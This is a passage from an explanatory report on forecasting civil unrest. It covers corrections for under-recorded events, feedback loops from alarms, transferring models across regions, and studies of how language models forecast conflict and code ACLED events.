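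The same idea gives a simple correction for missing riots. Because y is always 0 or 1, (p − y)² equals p² + (1 − 2p)y. If the dataset captures a share d of the months with a riot and contains no false ones, replacing y with y ÷ d gives

p² + (1 − 2p) × y ÷ d.

On average, this equals the score the forecaster would have received against the truth. With d at 0.30, it gives the correct scores of 0.210 and 0.254 for the two forecasts above.

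The correction depends on an accurate estimate of d. If an analyst assumed that detection was 60 percent instead of 30, the forecast of 0.09 would again score better than the forecast of 0.30. The forecast of 0.30 scores better only if the assumed figure is below about 46 percent. Each recorded riot month also counts more than three times, so the corrected score is unreliable for short records. This version is based only on algebra, and a country with a good police log would be a sensible place to test it first.

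### Alarms that attract observers

A forecast can also change the record it is later tested on. Suppose two provinces each have ten protests a month, and a dataset records 40 percent of them in both. A forecaster raises an alarm about the first province, a news agency and a monitoring group send people there, and the share recorded rises to 60 percent. The dataset now has six protests a month for the first province and four for the second. The alarm seems to have been right, and the next forecast will rank the first province higher.

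Researchers have studied this loop most closely in policing. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac showing how forecasting software can amplify biases already present in police records. In their simulation of drug policing in Oakland, officers went to the neighbourhoods the software picked, found crime there, and added it to the data for the next forecast.

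In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simplified model to prove how the loop works. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas and is more likely to choose the one where more crimes have been found so far. If visits turn up a crime 10 percent of the time in the first area and 11 percent in the second, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting data and on chance, and the officer never learns that the rates are equal.

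Companies that sell such software have replied that they rely on reports from victims, not on arrests. Ensign and colleagues found that reports which arrive regardless of where the officer is sent weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. The table applies their formula to the same two areas. The correct share for the second area is 52 percent.

| Weight given to independent reports | Share of visits to the second area |
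|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Most protest data come from media that don't follow forecasts, so protest forecasting probably belongs near the bottom of this table. It could move up if news agencies or the funders of local monitors began to rely on the same forecasts. This ranking is based on analogy and arithmetic, not on a measured feedback loop between unrest alarms and event counts.

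*Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a related cycle in the aid response in Yemen, based on interviews with 25 managers and analysts and a review of 47 reports and datasets. Aid groups needed money to collect evidence on problems such as sexual violence and the recruitment of children, but donors were reluctant to pay without evidence, so the gaps in the data remained. Forecasters could create the same cycle by sending monitors only where a model already shows high risk.

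Sending some observers to randomly chosen places weakens the loop, because their findings don't depend on earlier forecasts. To remove the loop, the forecaster also has to mark events reported only by observers who were sent in response to an alarm, and leave those events out of the training data.

### Checking for these errors

A forecaster can start by grouping places by how well the dataset covers them, then compare the model's Brier score in each group with that of a constant forecast of the group's own recorded rate. Raw Brier scores aren't comparable between groups, because fewer recorded events produce lower, and therefore better, scores. In the two provinces with 24 and six recorded riot months, forecasting the recorded rate scores 0.18 in the first and 0.06 in the second, so the model would appear to work better in the province with worse coverage.

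*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* compares new forecasting models with benchmarks. Their overall scores barely differed because fewer than 0.4 percent of the map cells had any recorded deaths in an average month. When the researchers ranked them country by country, the benchmarks did better in countries without violence, but the new models did clearly better in country-years with some recorded violence. This comparison still leaves out places whose violence went unrecorded.

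The next check is to train a model only on source counts, such as the number of outlets or articles covering each place. If it does nearly as well as the full model, the full model may have learned mostly where journalists work. But news volume can also be a real warning sign. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) reports that war between states became more likely when conflict-related news increased or grew more variable. Counts of articles on unrelated subjects, such as sport, are a better baseline because they are less likely to reflect rising tension.

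Neither check shows what the dataset missed. To find missed riots, the forecaster needs an independent record, at least for a sample of months. The sample should include months with no recorded riot, because those are the months in which a riot could have been missed. In the example with a true chance of 0.30 and a recorded rate of 0.09, about 23 percent of the months with no recorded riot had one, so checking 50 of them should reveal riots in 11 or 12.

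Freelance journalists can supply such a record, and Shaver and colleagues found that one or two per country were enough to add many events. But journalists won't find every event. The one in Peru said that after months of turmoil, people wanted to avoid anything to do with political violence, which made events harder to learn about. If the ranking of two forecasting models reverses when they are scored against a different outcome record, the forecaster shouldn't claim that either is better.

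Where an independent record is too expensive, comparing similar places can show where records may be incomplete. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) does this for crime by checking whether an area's reporting profile is consistent with those of the most similar areas. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much crime is missing, because the area may really be different.

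The outcomes used for scoring also need a fixed data version and date. ACLED's *Data Update* (2025) describes a batch of reports from a partner in Nigeria, published on 19 May 2025, that added 50 events and 328 deaths to the period from 29 November 2024 to 19 February 2025. Most of the new events were armed clashes in Borno state, so protest counts may hardly have changed, but a forecast of deaths in January could have scored differently in April and June. Razakason and colleagues consider the bias from reporting delays negligible once the reporting window has closed. Scoring a forecast at its deadline and again at least 20 weeks later therefore shows how much of its apparent error came from delayed reports.

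## Using a model in a region it was not trained on

Researchers have trained most short-range protest models on data from Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. A forecaster estimating the chance of a riot in Tajikistan or Chad will therefore probably have to use a model trained elsewhere, a practice called transfer. The new region can differ from the training region in four ways.

Unrest may be more or less common in the new region than in the one the model was trained on. In the news data used by *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), 22 percent of articles from four Indian newspapers were about protests, compared with 5 percent from the *People's Daily* and the *South China Morning Post*. A model that had learned the Indian share would predict too many protest articles in the other two papers. Measuring such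 a difference between regions requires local outcome data, a record of when unrest happened there.

The mix of inputs a model receives may also differ between regions. Chinta, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter*, collected 72 million English-language tweets from South Africa for 2014 to 2019, but only 261,000 from Ethiopia, which has almost twice as many people. A forecaster can detect such differences without outcome data by comparing the inputs from the two regions.

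The same conditions may relate differently to unrest in another region. Khokhlova and Korotayev found that mass protest was associated with repression in the Middle East and North Africa between 1970 and 2018, but not significantly in South America, sub-Saharan Africa or Western Europe. A model trained in the Middle East that uses repression as a predictor of unrest might therefore raise false alarms in Peru. The inputs would look normal, so only local data on outcomes can reveal the problem.

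The dataset may also capture a different share of events in the new region, as ACLED seems to do in Myanmar and South Africa. A forecaster can look up when coverage began and any known gaps, but needs an independent record to estimate how many events are missing.

A region's base rate of unrest depends on its conditions and on how people respond to them, and its recorded rate also depends on coverage. A low recorded rate can therefore have several causes, and they don't all need the same correction.

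### Correcting for the base rate

A model's forecast reflects both how common riots were in its training data and how strongly current conditions point to one. If only the base rate has changed, the forecaster can replace the old one with the new one:

new odds = model's odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

If a model was trained where riots occurred in 20 percent of country-months and is used where they occur in 2 percent, its forecasts can be adjusted by multiplying their odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. The base-rate odds are 1 to 4 (0.25) in the old region and 1 to 49 (0.0204) in the new one, so the ratio is 0.082. A forecast of 50 percent has odds of 1, so the adjusted odds are 0.082, a probability of about 7.5 percent.

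| Model's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 92.5% | 50% |

The formula assumes that the months before riots look alike in both regions, and that quiet months do too. If the base rate is lower only because the conditions that lead to riots are rarer, the correction counts the same difference twice. Suppose that in both regions riots occur in 50 percent of months with a jump in fuel prices and 10 percent of other months. Prices jump in 25 percent of months in the old region, which gives a base rate of 20 percent, and in 5 percent of months in the new one, which gives 12 percent. The model's forecasts of 50 and 10 percent are already right for the new region, but correcting for the lower base rate would reduce them to 35 and 6 percent.

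The forecaster can check for double counting by averaging the model's uncorrected forecasts over the new region. Here the average is 12 percent, the same as the local base rate, so no correction is needed.

The correction also fails if the relation between price jumps and riots is different in the new region. Suppose the region has a base rate of 2 percent and price jumps have no effect on riots there, perhaps because the government compensates households. The true chance is then 2 percent every month, but the corrected model gives 7.5 percent in months with a jump and 0.9 percent in the others. If prices jump in about one month in six, the errors cancel out and the average forecast matches the base rate, even though the forecast for every month is wrong.

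Under-recording makes the corrected forecast too low. If the dataset captures only 20 percent of the months with a riot, a recorded base rate of 2 percent implies a true rate of 10 percent. Using 10 percent in the formula turns the forecast of 50 percent into 31 percent, provided the training region's records were complete. The chance that the dataset will show a riot is a fifth of that, or about 6 percent. The original forecast of 7.5 percent was reasonable for a question resolved with ACLED data, but far too low for an aid agency that needs to know the chance of a riot, recorded or not.

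### Leaving a region out

Researchers can measure how well a model transfers by treating a region they already have data on as if it were new. In a leave-one-region-out test, they train the model on every region but one, score its forecasts for the region left out, and repeat until each region has been left out once.

Holding out a random fifth of all country-months is a much easier test than holding out whole countries, because nearly every country then appears in both the training and the test data. If five countries had riots in 90 percent of months and five others in 10 percent, a model that used only each country's identity would have an AUC of 0.90 on a random split. In a country missing from the training data, the same model would have no basis for ranking one month above another. Removing country names from the data doesn't solve this, since a fixed input such as land area identifies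 a country just as well.

A study of satellite images shows how much a model's test results can be inflated when the same places appear in the training and test data. Researchers trained a neural network on images of city neighbourhoods, each covering one square kilometre and taken one to two days before ACLED recorded a protest or riot there. For each of these 18,631 images, they added ten from other urban areas in the same satellite scene, at least 10 kilometres away. The network classified 97 percent of the test images correctly, although always answering "no protest" would have been right for 91 percent. It found 75 percent of the protest sites, and 94 percent of the images it flagged were protest sites.

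But the protest images came from only 1,089 neighbourhoods, about 17 per neighbourhood, so the network could have learned what particular neighbourhoods looked like. When the researchers used one protest image per neighbourhood and an equal number of comparison images, accuracy fell to 65 percent, compared with 54 percent for always answering "no protest". The network then had only about 1 percent as many images, which must account for some of the drop.

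A good transfer test separates the years as well as the regions. Food prices and pandemics can affect several continents at once, so a model trained on 2020 in Africa may already have learned something about 2020 in Asia. Researchers should also avoid adjusting the model after they see the results. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), which is about escalation in armed conflict, followed this rule for 300 cases from 12 countries that were not in its main dataset.

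Forecasters should also report results for each region separately. In a study of childhood anaemia, *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) trained models on one country at a time and tested them on 15 others. The results varied more between countries than between types of model. A model could work well when moved from country A to country B but badly in the other direction, and some countries were hard to predict whichever country the training data came from. If protests behave similarly, a good average score would be weak evidence that a model works in a particular country, such as Chad.

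### A direct test on protest news

The closest thing to a transfer test for protests involves recognising them in the news rather than forecasting them. *Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams trained programs on English-language articles from India, then used them to identify which articles in two new sets, one from India and one from China, reported a protest. The table gives some of the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, protest articles and other articles.

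| Program | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall, across articles and sentences | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Best at classifying articles | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Organisers' simple baseline | 0.83 | 0.49 |

All eleven programs with scores for both countries did worse on the Chinese articles than on the Indian ones. The baseline tied for first in India but came eighth in China, so a forecaster choosing a program by its Indian score could easily have picked one that transferred badly. The best overall program's score fell less when it had to pick out individual sentences about protests, from 0.70 in India to 0.60 in China. Another team's score on that task hardly changed, going from 0.65 to 0.64.

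Scores may have fallen partly because protest articles are rarer in China. Suppose they made up 22 percent of the Indian test set and 5 percent of the Chinese one, the shares given earlier. A program that found 70 percent of protest articles and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the rest in both countries would then score 0.81 in India and 0.69 in China, despite being equally good at telling the articles apart. The best overall program's score fell further than that, so it probably had some trouble with the Chinese articles themselves.

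Errors like these can enter a forecast unnoticed. If a forecaster uses such a program to count protests in a new country, the counts will be less reliable there, even if the forecasting model itself transfers perfectly.

### Tests on violence and armed conflict

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) used unusually rich data on Colombia and Indonesia, including hundreds of local conditions. They tried to predict civil war attacks and clashes in Colombia, and many kinds of violent incidents in Indonesia, such as ethnic, electoral and land disputes and mob justice. In one test, they randomly split each country's localities in half, trained their models on one half and tested them on the other.

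| Outcome in a locality and year | Indonesia, AUC | Colombia, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violent event | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| At least five violent events | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| A sharp rise from the year before | 0.86 | 0.80 |

These scores for new localities within the same country are about the same as the models' scores when forecasting the following year in localities they were trained on. Leaving out all data on past violence also changed the scores only slightly, which suggests the models could be useful in places where such data don't go back far.

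However, the researchers never trained a model on Colombia and tested it on Indonesia. They trained on a random half of the localities, so most of the test localities probably had a neighbour in the training half, and the same project had recorded both. The models also mostly identified places that were violent year after year, and did badly at predicting when a place would be more violent than its own average. Some of the best predictors also differed between the two countries, such as rugged terrain in Colombia and religious and ethnic diversity in Indonesia.

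Weather and commodity prices were more useful for predicting violence in new localities than in new years. Blattman and colleagues suggest that this was due to a lack of common support, meaning that the test data contain conditions absent from the training data. If prices were stable throughout the training years, the model can't learn how a crash affects violence. When researchers split the data by locality instead, the training and test data both include the same crash. A new region, like a new year, can easily have conditions that are absent from the training data.

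Other researchers have built a separate model for each region. *Predictive models of world conflict* (Shallcross and Ahner, 2020) does this to predict countries' moves into and out of violent conflict. The useful predictors differed between regions, and within a region they depended on whether the country was already in conflict.

Separate models of revolutionary unrest in sub-Saharan Africa, Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa used 43 inputs and covered 1950 to 2022. Armed conflict in the previous year was by far the strongest predictor of new armed conflict in all three regions. Unarmed campaigns to overthrow a government or to secede had no such common predictor. Falling exports were among the strongest predictors in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and population density was the strongest demographic predictor in the Middle East and North Africa. Measures of corruption were useful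 in every region except sub-Saharan Africa.

This suggests that models of armed conflict may transfer better than models of mass protest. But the evidence is weak, because the lists of predictors can differ between regions even if the underlying relations don't. Related inputs, such as income and infant mortality, can carry similar information, and with few campaigns in a region, which one a model uses can depend on chance. A stronger test would be to train a model on two of the regions and compare its forecasts in the third with those of a model trained there. The result may also not apply to ordinary protests, which are much smaller and more common than revolutionary campaigns.

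None of these experiments forecast protests in a country left out of training, so the high AUCs from Colombia and Indonesia can't be used to estimate how well a protest model would work in a new country.

### Can tweets and satellite images fill the gap?

Tweets and satellite images are attractive inputs for a region with little press coverage because a forecaster can collect them without local newspapers. The forecaster still has to match both to a record of past protests, which the studies here took from ACLED.

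Chinta and colleagues examined two events in detail. During riots in and around Johannesburg in September 2019, almost 30 percent of South African tweets on the peak day were about unrest. In September 2018, thousands of people marched in Addis Ababa after ethnic violence in nearby Burayu. The share of Ethiopian tweets about unrest peaked at just over 30 percent, but that was only about 150 tweets, and the most common hashtag that week appeared 12 times. A few dozen people posting about something else could have changed the Ethiopian figure considerably.

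Neither country had a gradual build-up of tweets beforehand. People seem to have used Twitter mainly to react to events, so it would have been more useful for detecting these two than for forecasting them. By contrast, EMBERS, the Latin American system, relied heavily on announcements of planned protests.

The researchers also trained a model on tweets from 42 countries to identify the days on which ACLED recorded a protest or riot. The training data covered 2014 to 2016 and the test data covered 2018 and 2019, but every country could appear in both periods, so this did not test transfer to new countries. The model's F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.29 for random guessing. Random guessing had a precision of about 0.32, which implies that roughly 32 percent of the test days had an event. Predicting an event every day would then have given an F1 of about 0.48, slightly better than the model's,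 but the model's alarms were much more reliable, with a precision of 0.58.

The score of 0.45 is for a version of the model without place names. Including them raised the F1 to 0.50, but the model then relied on words such as "addis" and "ethiopia" to identify Ethiopian protests, and these are no help in Senegal. The version without place names used words such as "injured" and "inhuman", and did better in the countries where the other version had done worst. A forecaster planning to use a model in a new country should therefore usually leave out place names and accept the lower F1.

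The satellite network estimates where in a city protests are likely, not when they will happen. Because the comparison images came from at least 10 kilometres away, it may partly have learned to tell city centres from suburbs. In a separate test with equal numbers of protest and comparison images, its accuracy ranged from 78 percent in Peru to 95 percent in Lebanon, but it had trained on images from all 24 countries in the test. ACLED's entries for Beirut name only twelve neighbourhoods, so the network may have recognised some of them. A relief agency could use these images to help decide where in a city to store supplies, but not yet to predict which month to expect unrest in a country that ACLED covers poorly.

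### What can be done with the data available

The choice of remedy depends mostly on how much local data the forecaster has.

| Remedy | Local data needed | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs available everywhere | The inputs | Missing inputs |
| Reweighting | The inputs | A different mix of conditions |
| Base-rate correction | An estimate of the base rate | A different base rate |
| Recalibration | Recorded outcomes, preferably with dozens of events | A different base rate; forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious |
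| Regional effects with pooling | Some recorded outcomes | A different relation |

None of these corrects for poor recording, which needs the methods described earlier for estimating missing events.

The simplest precaution is to build the model from inputs that exist in every country. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses just three: the type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. A model with these inputs can produce a forecast for almost any country, but the forecast may be wrong. In the models of revolutionary unrest, for instance, higher infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa went with a lower chance of an unarmed campaign, so a model that assumed the opposite relationship would make errors there.

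Reweighting makes the training data resemble the new region. If fuel prices jump in 5 percent of training months but 60 percent of months in the new region, each training month with a jump gets a weight of 60 ÷ 5 = 12, and each of the others gets 40 ÷ 95 = 0.42. A simple model will then fit the months with price jumps more closely. But most of the information now comes from very few months, so 100 training months are worth only about 14 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help if prices never jumped in the training data.

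Recalibration uses local outcomes to adjust the forecasts. The forecaster fits

new log-odds = a + b × model's log-odds,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With b at 1, the formula shifts every forecast by the same amount, as the base-rate correction does. A value between 0 and 1 means that the model's forecasts are too extreme for the new region. At 0, they contain no useful information there, and the forecaster should use the base rate alone.

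It is hard to get enough events. Ten events determine a rate only to within a factor of about two, and at a base rate of 2 percent per month, observing ten takes about 500 country-months, or nearly 42 years for one country. Provincial data provide more observations, but provinces in the same country often have unrest at the same time, so ten provinces don't provide ten times as much information as one. With only a handful of events, it is safer to estimate only a and leave b at 1.

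The most ambitious remedy extends partial pooling by letting the effects of conditions vary between regions, as well as the base rates. Suppose a jump in fuel prices multiplies the odds of a riot by 1, 2, 2 and 4 in four training regions. For a fifth region with no outcome data, the best starting estimate is about 2, but anything from 1 to 4 is plausible. If the base rate is 5 percent in ordinary months, the forecast for a month with a price jump is about 10 percent, with a range of 5 to 17 percent. A model that used a single worldwide effect would give the 10 percent without the range. As outcomes from the fifth region accumulate, the estimate moves towards the effect observed there.

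Pooling also requires deciding which regions count as similar. Braha notes that researchers can define a country's neighbours by shared social and cultural characteristics instead of borders. Kallus did something like this in his forecasts for 18 countries. His model was given each country's cluster of similar countries but not the country's identity, so it had to use patterns that the cluster shared. This design makes it possible to add a new country, but the training data covered all 18, so his results don't show how well the model would forecast a country it wasn't trained on.

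### When to withhold the forecast

A forecaster should publish a transferred model's forecast only if the model beat the base rate in the left-out regions most like the new one and current conditions in the new region fall within the range of the model's training data. Otherwise, the local base rate is a better forecast. The forecaster should recalculate the chosen forecast under the lowest and highest plausible detection probabilities. If the results would lead to different decisions, the forecaster should withhold the forecast and explain what information is missing.

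For a region where the dataset shows riots in 2 percent of months, the earlier forecast of 50 percent falls to 7.5 percent after correction if the records are complete, and to 31 percent if they capture only a fifth of the months with riots. An agency that moves its staff when the risk exceeds 25 percent would keep its staff in place in the first case and move them in the second. The corrected risk exceeds 25 percent when the dataset captures less than about 26 percent of riot months, so the agency needs to know whether coverage in the region is above or below that level before it can use the forecast.

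## Forecasting unrest with large language models

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Forecasters can ask one for a forecast, such as the probability of a riot in country X next month, or give it news reports and have it fill in the rows of an event dataset. ACLED already uses a language model for a small part of that data entry, sorting protests by size.

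Some countries have much more written about them than others, which affects both forecasting and event coding. A model asked for a forecast has probably been trained on far more text about Israel than about the Central African Republic, and a web search will also find more about Israel. Where information is scarce, the forecast may depend mostly on the country's reputation. A model that codes events is given the report and needs less background, but it can still misread the names of local groups or an unfamiliar style of reporting.

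### Articles per event in 22 countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured how unevenly the news covers 22 countries, most of them with active conflicts, and then tested two language models on them. The measure is

attention ratio = average monthly news articles ÷ average monthly ACLED events,

for January 2020 to February 2026. The articles are those that GDELT's software had linked to protest, coercion or violence, with each web address counted once.

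Myanmar had the lowest ratio, at 0.29 articles per event, and Israel the highest, at 63.9. South Sudan had 1.02, Ukraine 4.21 and Iran 12.12. Ukraine had more articles than any other country, about 1.1 million, but ACLED also recorded 266,664 events there.

The ratio depends on how thoroughly ACLED records events as well as on how much the press writes. If ACLED had recorded half as many events in Myanmar, the ratio there would have doubled with the same number of articles. Nemkova argues that ACLED misses more events in neglected countries and that the true gap is therefore probably wider. That may be right for some neglected countries, but ACLED seems to record events in Myanmar unusually well, capturing 85 percent of those in Shaver and colleagues' photo and video search. Nemkova also describes the articles as English-language, although GDELT has included machine-translated news since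 2015.

### Forecasts from a country's name

The models had to forecast whether deaths in armed conflict over a 30-day period would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. They received only the name of the country and the dates, and answered yes or no. The test covered the latest 30 months for each country, for a total of 660 cases. Deaths escalated in 132 of them.

For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression on the earlier months. Its inputs were eleven figures describing the 30 days before the forecast, such as total deaths, the number of events and the recent trend, but not the country's name.

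In the seven countries with at most two articles per event, Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases, of which 53 escalated. In the four countries with more than ten articles per event, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred. The table gives F1 scores.

| Forecaster | Little covered | In between | Heavily covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
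| Always predicting escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

The regression had the best overall score but only tied with Llama on F1 in the countries with little coverage. There it raised about 117 alarms and caught 34 of the 53 escalations, while Llama raised 210 alarms and caught all 53.

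Nemkova then added ACLED's event counts for three earlier months to the prompt. Overall F1 fell for both models. In the little-covered group, Llama no longer predicted escalation in every case. Its precision there rose from 25 to 30 percent, but its recall fell from 100 to 40 percent. GPT-4o's precision and recall both fell. Only 19 percent of its escalation predictions in that group were correct, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The effect varied a lot between countries. In Myanmar, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.75, though there were only three escalations to predict.

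### How much the test can establish

Nemkova concludes that language models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them. The models' answers fit that description, but the test's design encouraged such answers. A person asked about Yemen in a certain month, without knowing how many people had died there recently, would have little reason to answer differently from one month to the next. The yes-or-no format also hid whether a model assigned escalation a probability of 51 percent or 95 percent.

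The pattern also fits a country's reputation better than its press coverage. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 Israeli cases and in every case for Ukraine, Sudan and Haiti, although Israel had the most press coverage of any country. It missed all 14 escalations in Colombia and Lebanon.

The comparison with the regression is also not quite fair. The question was about deaths, and the regression's inputs included deaths in the preceding 30 days. The language models got counts of events, not deaths, and the counts stopped before those 30 days began. The regression was also trained on earlier months from the same countries. The experiment therefore shows that a statistical model that needs little computing power was the better tool, but not that a language model would fail if it had the same figures. Nemkova leaves that test to future work.

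The result for heavily covered countries rests on five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. If the cases are independent, a forecaster who misses all five could still have a true recall of about 50 percent. The regression raised an alarm for the Israeli case, in October 2023, but it could hardly have predicted the Hamas attack from figures on the previous month's violence, so its perfect recall in this group is probably partly luck.

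ACLED also supplied the outcomes, so a rise in deaths that it did not record counted as no escalation. The test does not directly measure skill at forecasting protests, which can grow while deaths in armed conflict fall.

Both models were also well behind the best available by late 2026, and neither could search the web. Access to more text doesn't always improve accuracy, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 classified the coming month's conflict trend in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran under one of four labels, first from memory and then with retrieved text. Retrieval didn't raise accuracy in any of the five countries, and in Iran accuracy fell from 47 to 34 percent. GPT-4's best result from memory was 75 percent in Sudan, but its other scores there imply that it gave every month the same label. GPT-4 is even older than those two models, so these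 results are more useful as a reason to read accuracy figures carefully than as a guide to current models.

### ForecastBench's questions about protests

ForecastBench is a better source on newer models, and some of its questions are about protests and riots. A program updates its question bank every night by filling in templates with a country and a type of event. The question about Sri Lanka described earlier begins "Will there be more 'Protests' in Sri Lanka for the 30 days before". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also gives an example of the tenfold version, which is about deaths in Finland. If Finland's recent average is zero, the question resolves yes only if there are more than ten deaths.

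In the original question bank, 3,220 of the 6,435 questions came from ACLED. ACLED's share of the test is much smaller, because Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers from each source. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that each round now has 250 "dataset" questions, which come from ACLED and four other sources on topics such as share prices and French temperatures. An equal split would give ACLED about 50, including questions about battles, explosions and other events that aren't unrest.

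Each dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the forecasts resolved so far are for the shortest periods. For these, as with the first Sri Lankan date, a forecaster who can look up the latest count already has much of the answer. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had no access to ACLED and relied on web search, so it would have had more difficulty with a country whose protests rarely appear online.

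*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that such questions test performance on a few narrow time series, not general judgement. That is a serious weakness in a general test of forecasting, but it matters less to someone who wants to forecast one of those series, such as the number of protests ACLED will record next month.

### Comparisons with superforecasters

In the first round, held in July 2024, Karger and colleagues compared language models with 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. On dataset questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.118. The best language model listed scored 0.138 and the general public 0.153. Giving models recent news did not improve their results.

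*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that language models caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May of that year. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. Many of the leading entries do more than prompt a single model. Cassi AI's system, which led the main leaderboard, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, and combines the forecasts of several models.

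Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, found that its professional forecasters were well ahead of language models.

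The newest results from Metaculus largely remove that last argument. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a gap far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

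By late 2026, the best systems with search were roughly level with the best human forecasters on general questions. It is not known whether this holds for protests in Chad. The Forecasting Research Institute's July results combine ACLED questions with questions about share prices, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown by country. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, gives overall, dataset and market scores.

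An average could easily hide poor forecasts for countries with little coverage. If ACLED supplied a fifth of the dataset questions and a third of those were about such countries, a Brier score 0.05 worse on that third would worsen a model's dataset score by only about 0.003.

Researchers could work out the missing breakdown, because Karger and colleagues publish the questions, forecasts and outcomes. Each round has about 50 ACLED questions, so they would have to combine many rounds and group countries by coverage. They would also need a base-rate forecast for the same questions, because always answering 0 percent can score well when few questions resolve yes.

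### Turning text into event records

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested language models on classifying events rather than forecasting them. The models were given descriptions of 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, and had to assign each event to one of ACLED's six types, which include protests, riots, battles and violence against civilians. The study tested four small general-purpose models and two that the researchers trained on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA.

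| Model | Accuracy in Nigeria | Accuracy in Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 62% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 76% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 70% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97% | 94% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97% | 96% |

All six models did better in Nigeria. The gap was nearly ten percentage points for three of the general models and less than one point for AfroConfliLLAMA. Training on African events therefore raised accuracy and nearly closed the gap between the two countries.

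Some of that gain may come from learning ACLED's writing style. The texts were notes that ACLED's coders write in a fairly regular form, not newspaper articles. Muki and Owolabi examined 20 cases and found that the part of the text that most influenced AfroConfliBERT was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 12 of them and a punctuation mark in the other 8. A model that depends on punctuation in ACLED's notes could do much worse on a story from a Cameroonian newspaper.

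Protests were the easiest type of event to recognise, and the models found nearly all of them in both countries. However, a model that finds every protest will still overcount them if it also labels other events as protests. Olmo's F1 for protests was 0.72 in Nigeria and 0.19 in Cameroon. If Olmo found every protest in Cameroon, an F1 of 0.19 means that only about 11 percent of the events it labelled as protests were protests, so its count would have been about nine times the true number. The sample contained few protests, so the exact figure is uncertain.

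The wording of a report also affected the labels. Inserting "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" into Nigerian descriptions changed the label in about 20 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for neutral insertions. Labels from the two models trained on African events were much more stable. A general model could assign different event types to the same clash depending on whether a state newspaper or an opposition website reported it.

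### How much bias by actor remained

Muki and Owolabi also compared events involving state forces with those involving other groups. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA labelled state events as violence against civilians 32 percentage points less often than non-state events. The gap was 31 points for AfroConfliBERT and 36 for the untrained Llama. They treat these gaps as bias that training did not remove.

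Most of the gap for the trained models must come from ACLED's labels, though. AfroConfliLLAMA classified 97 percent of the 1,000 Nigerian events correctly, so it made about 30 errors. With 500 events in each group, one error can change the gap by at most 0.2 points, and 30 errors by at most 6. ACLED's labels for the same events must therefore have a gap of at least 26 points. That gap could reflect what the armed groups and the army did, or how the sources reported their actions.

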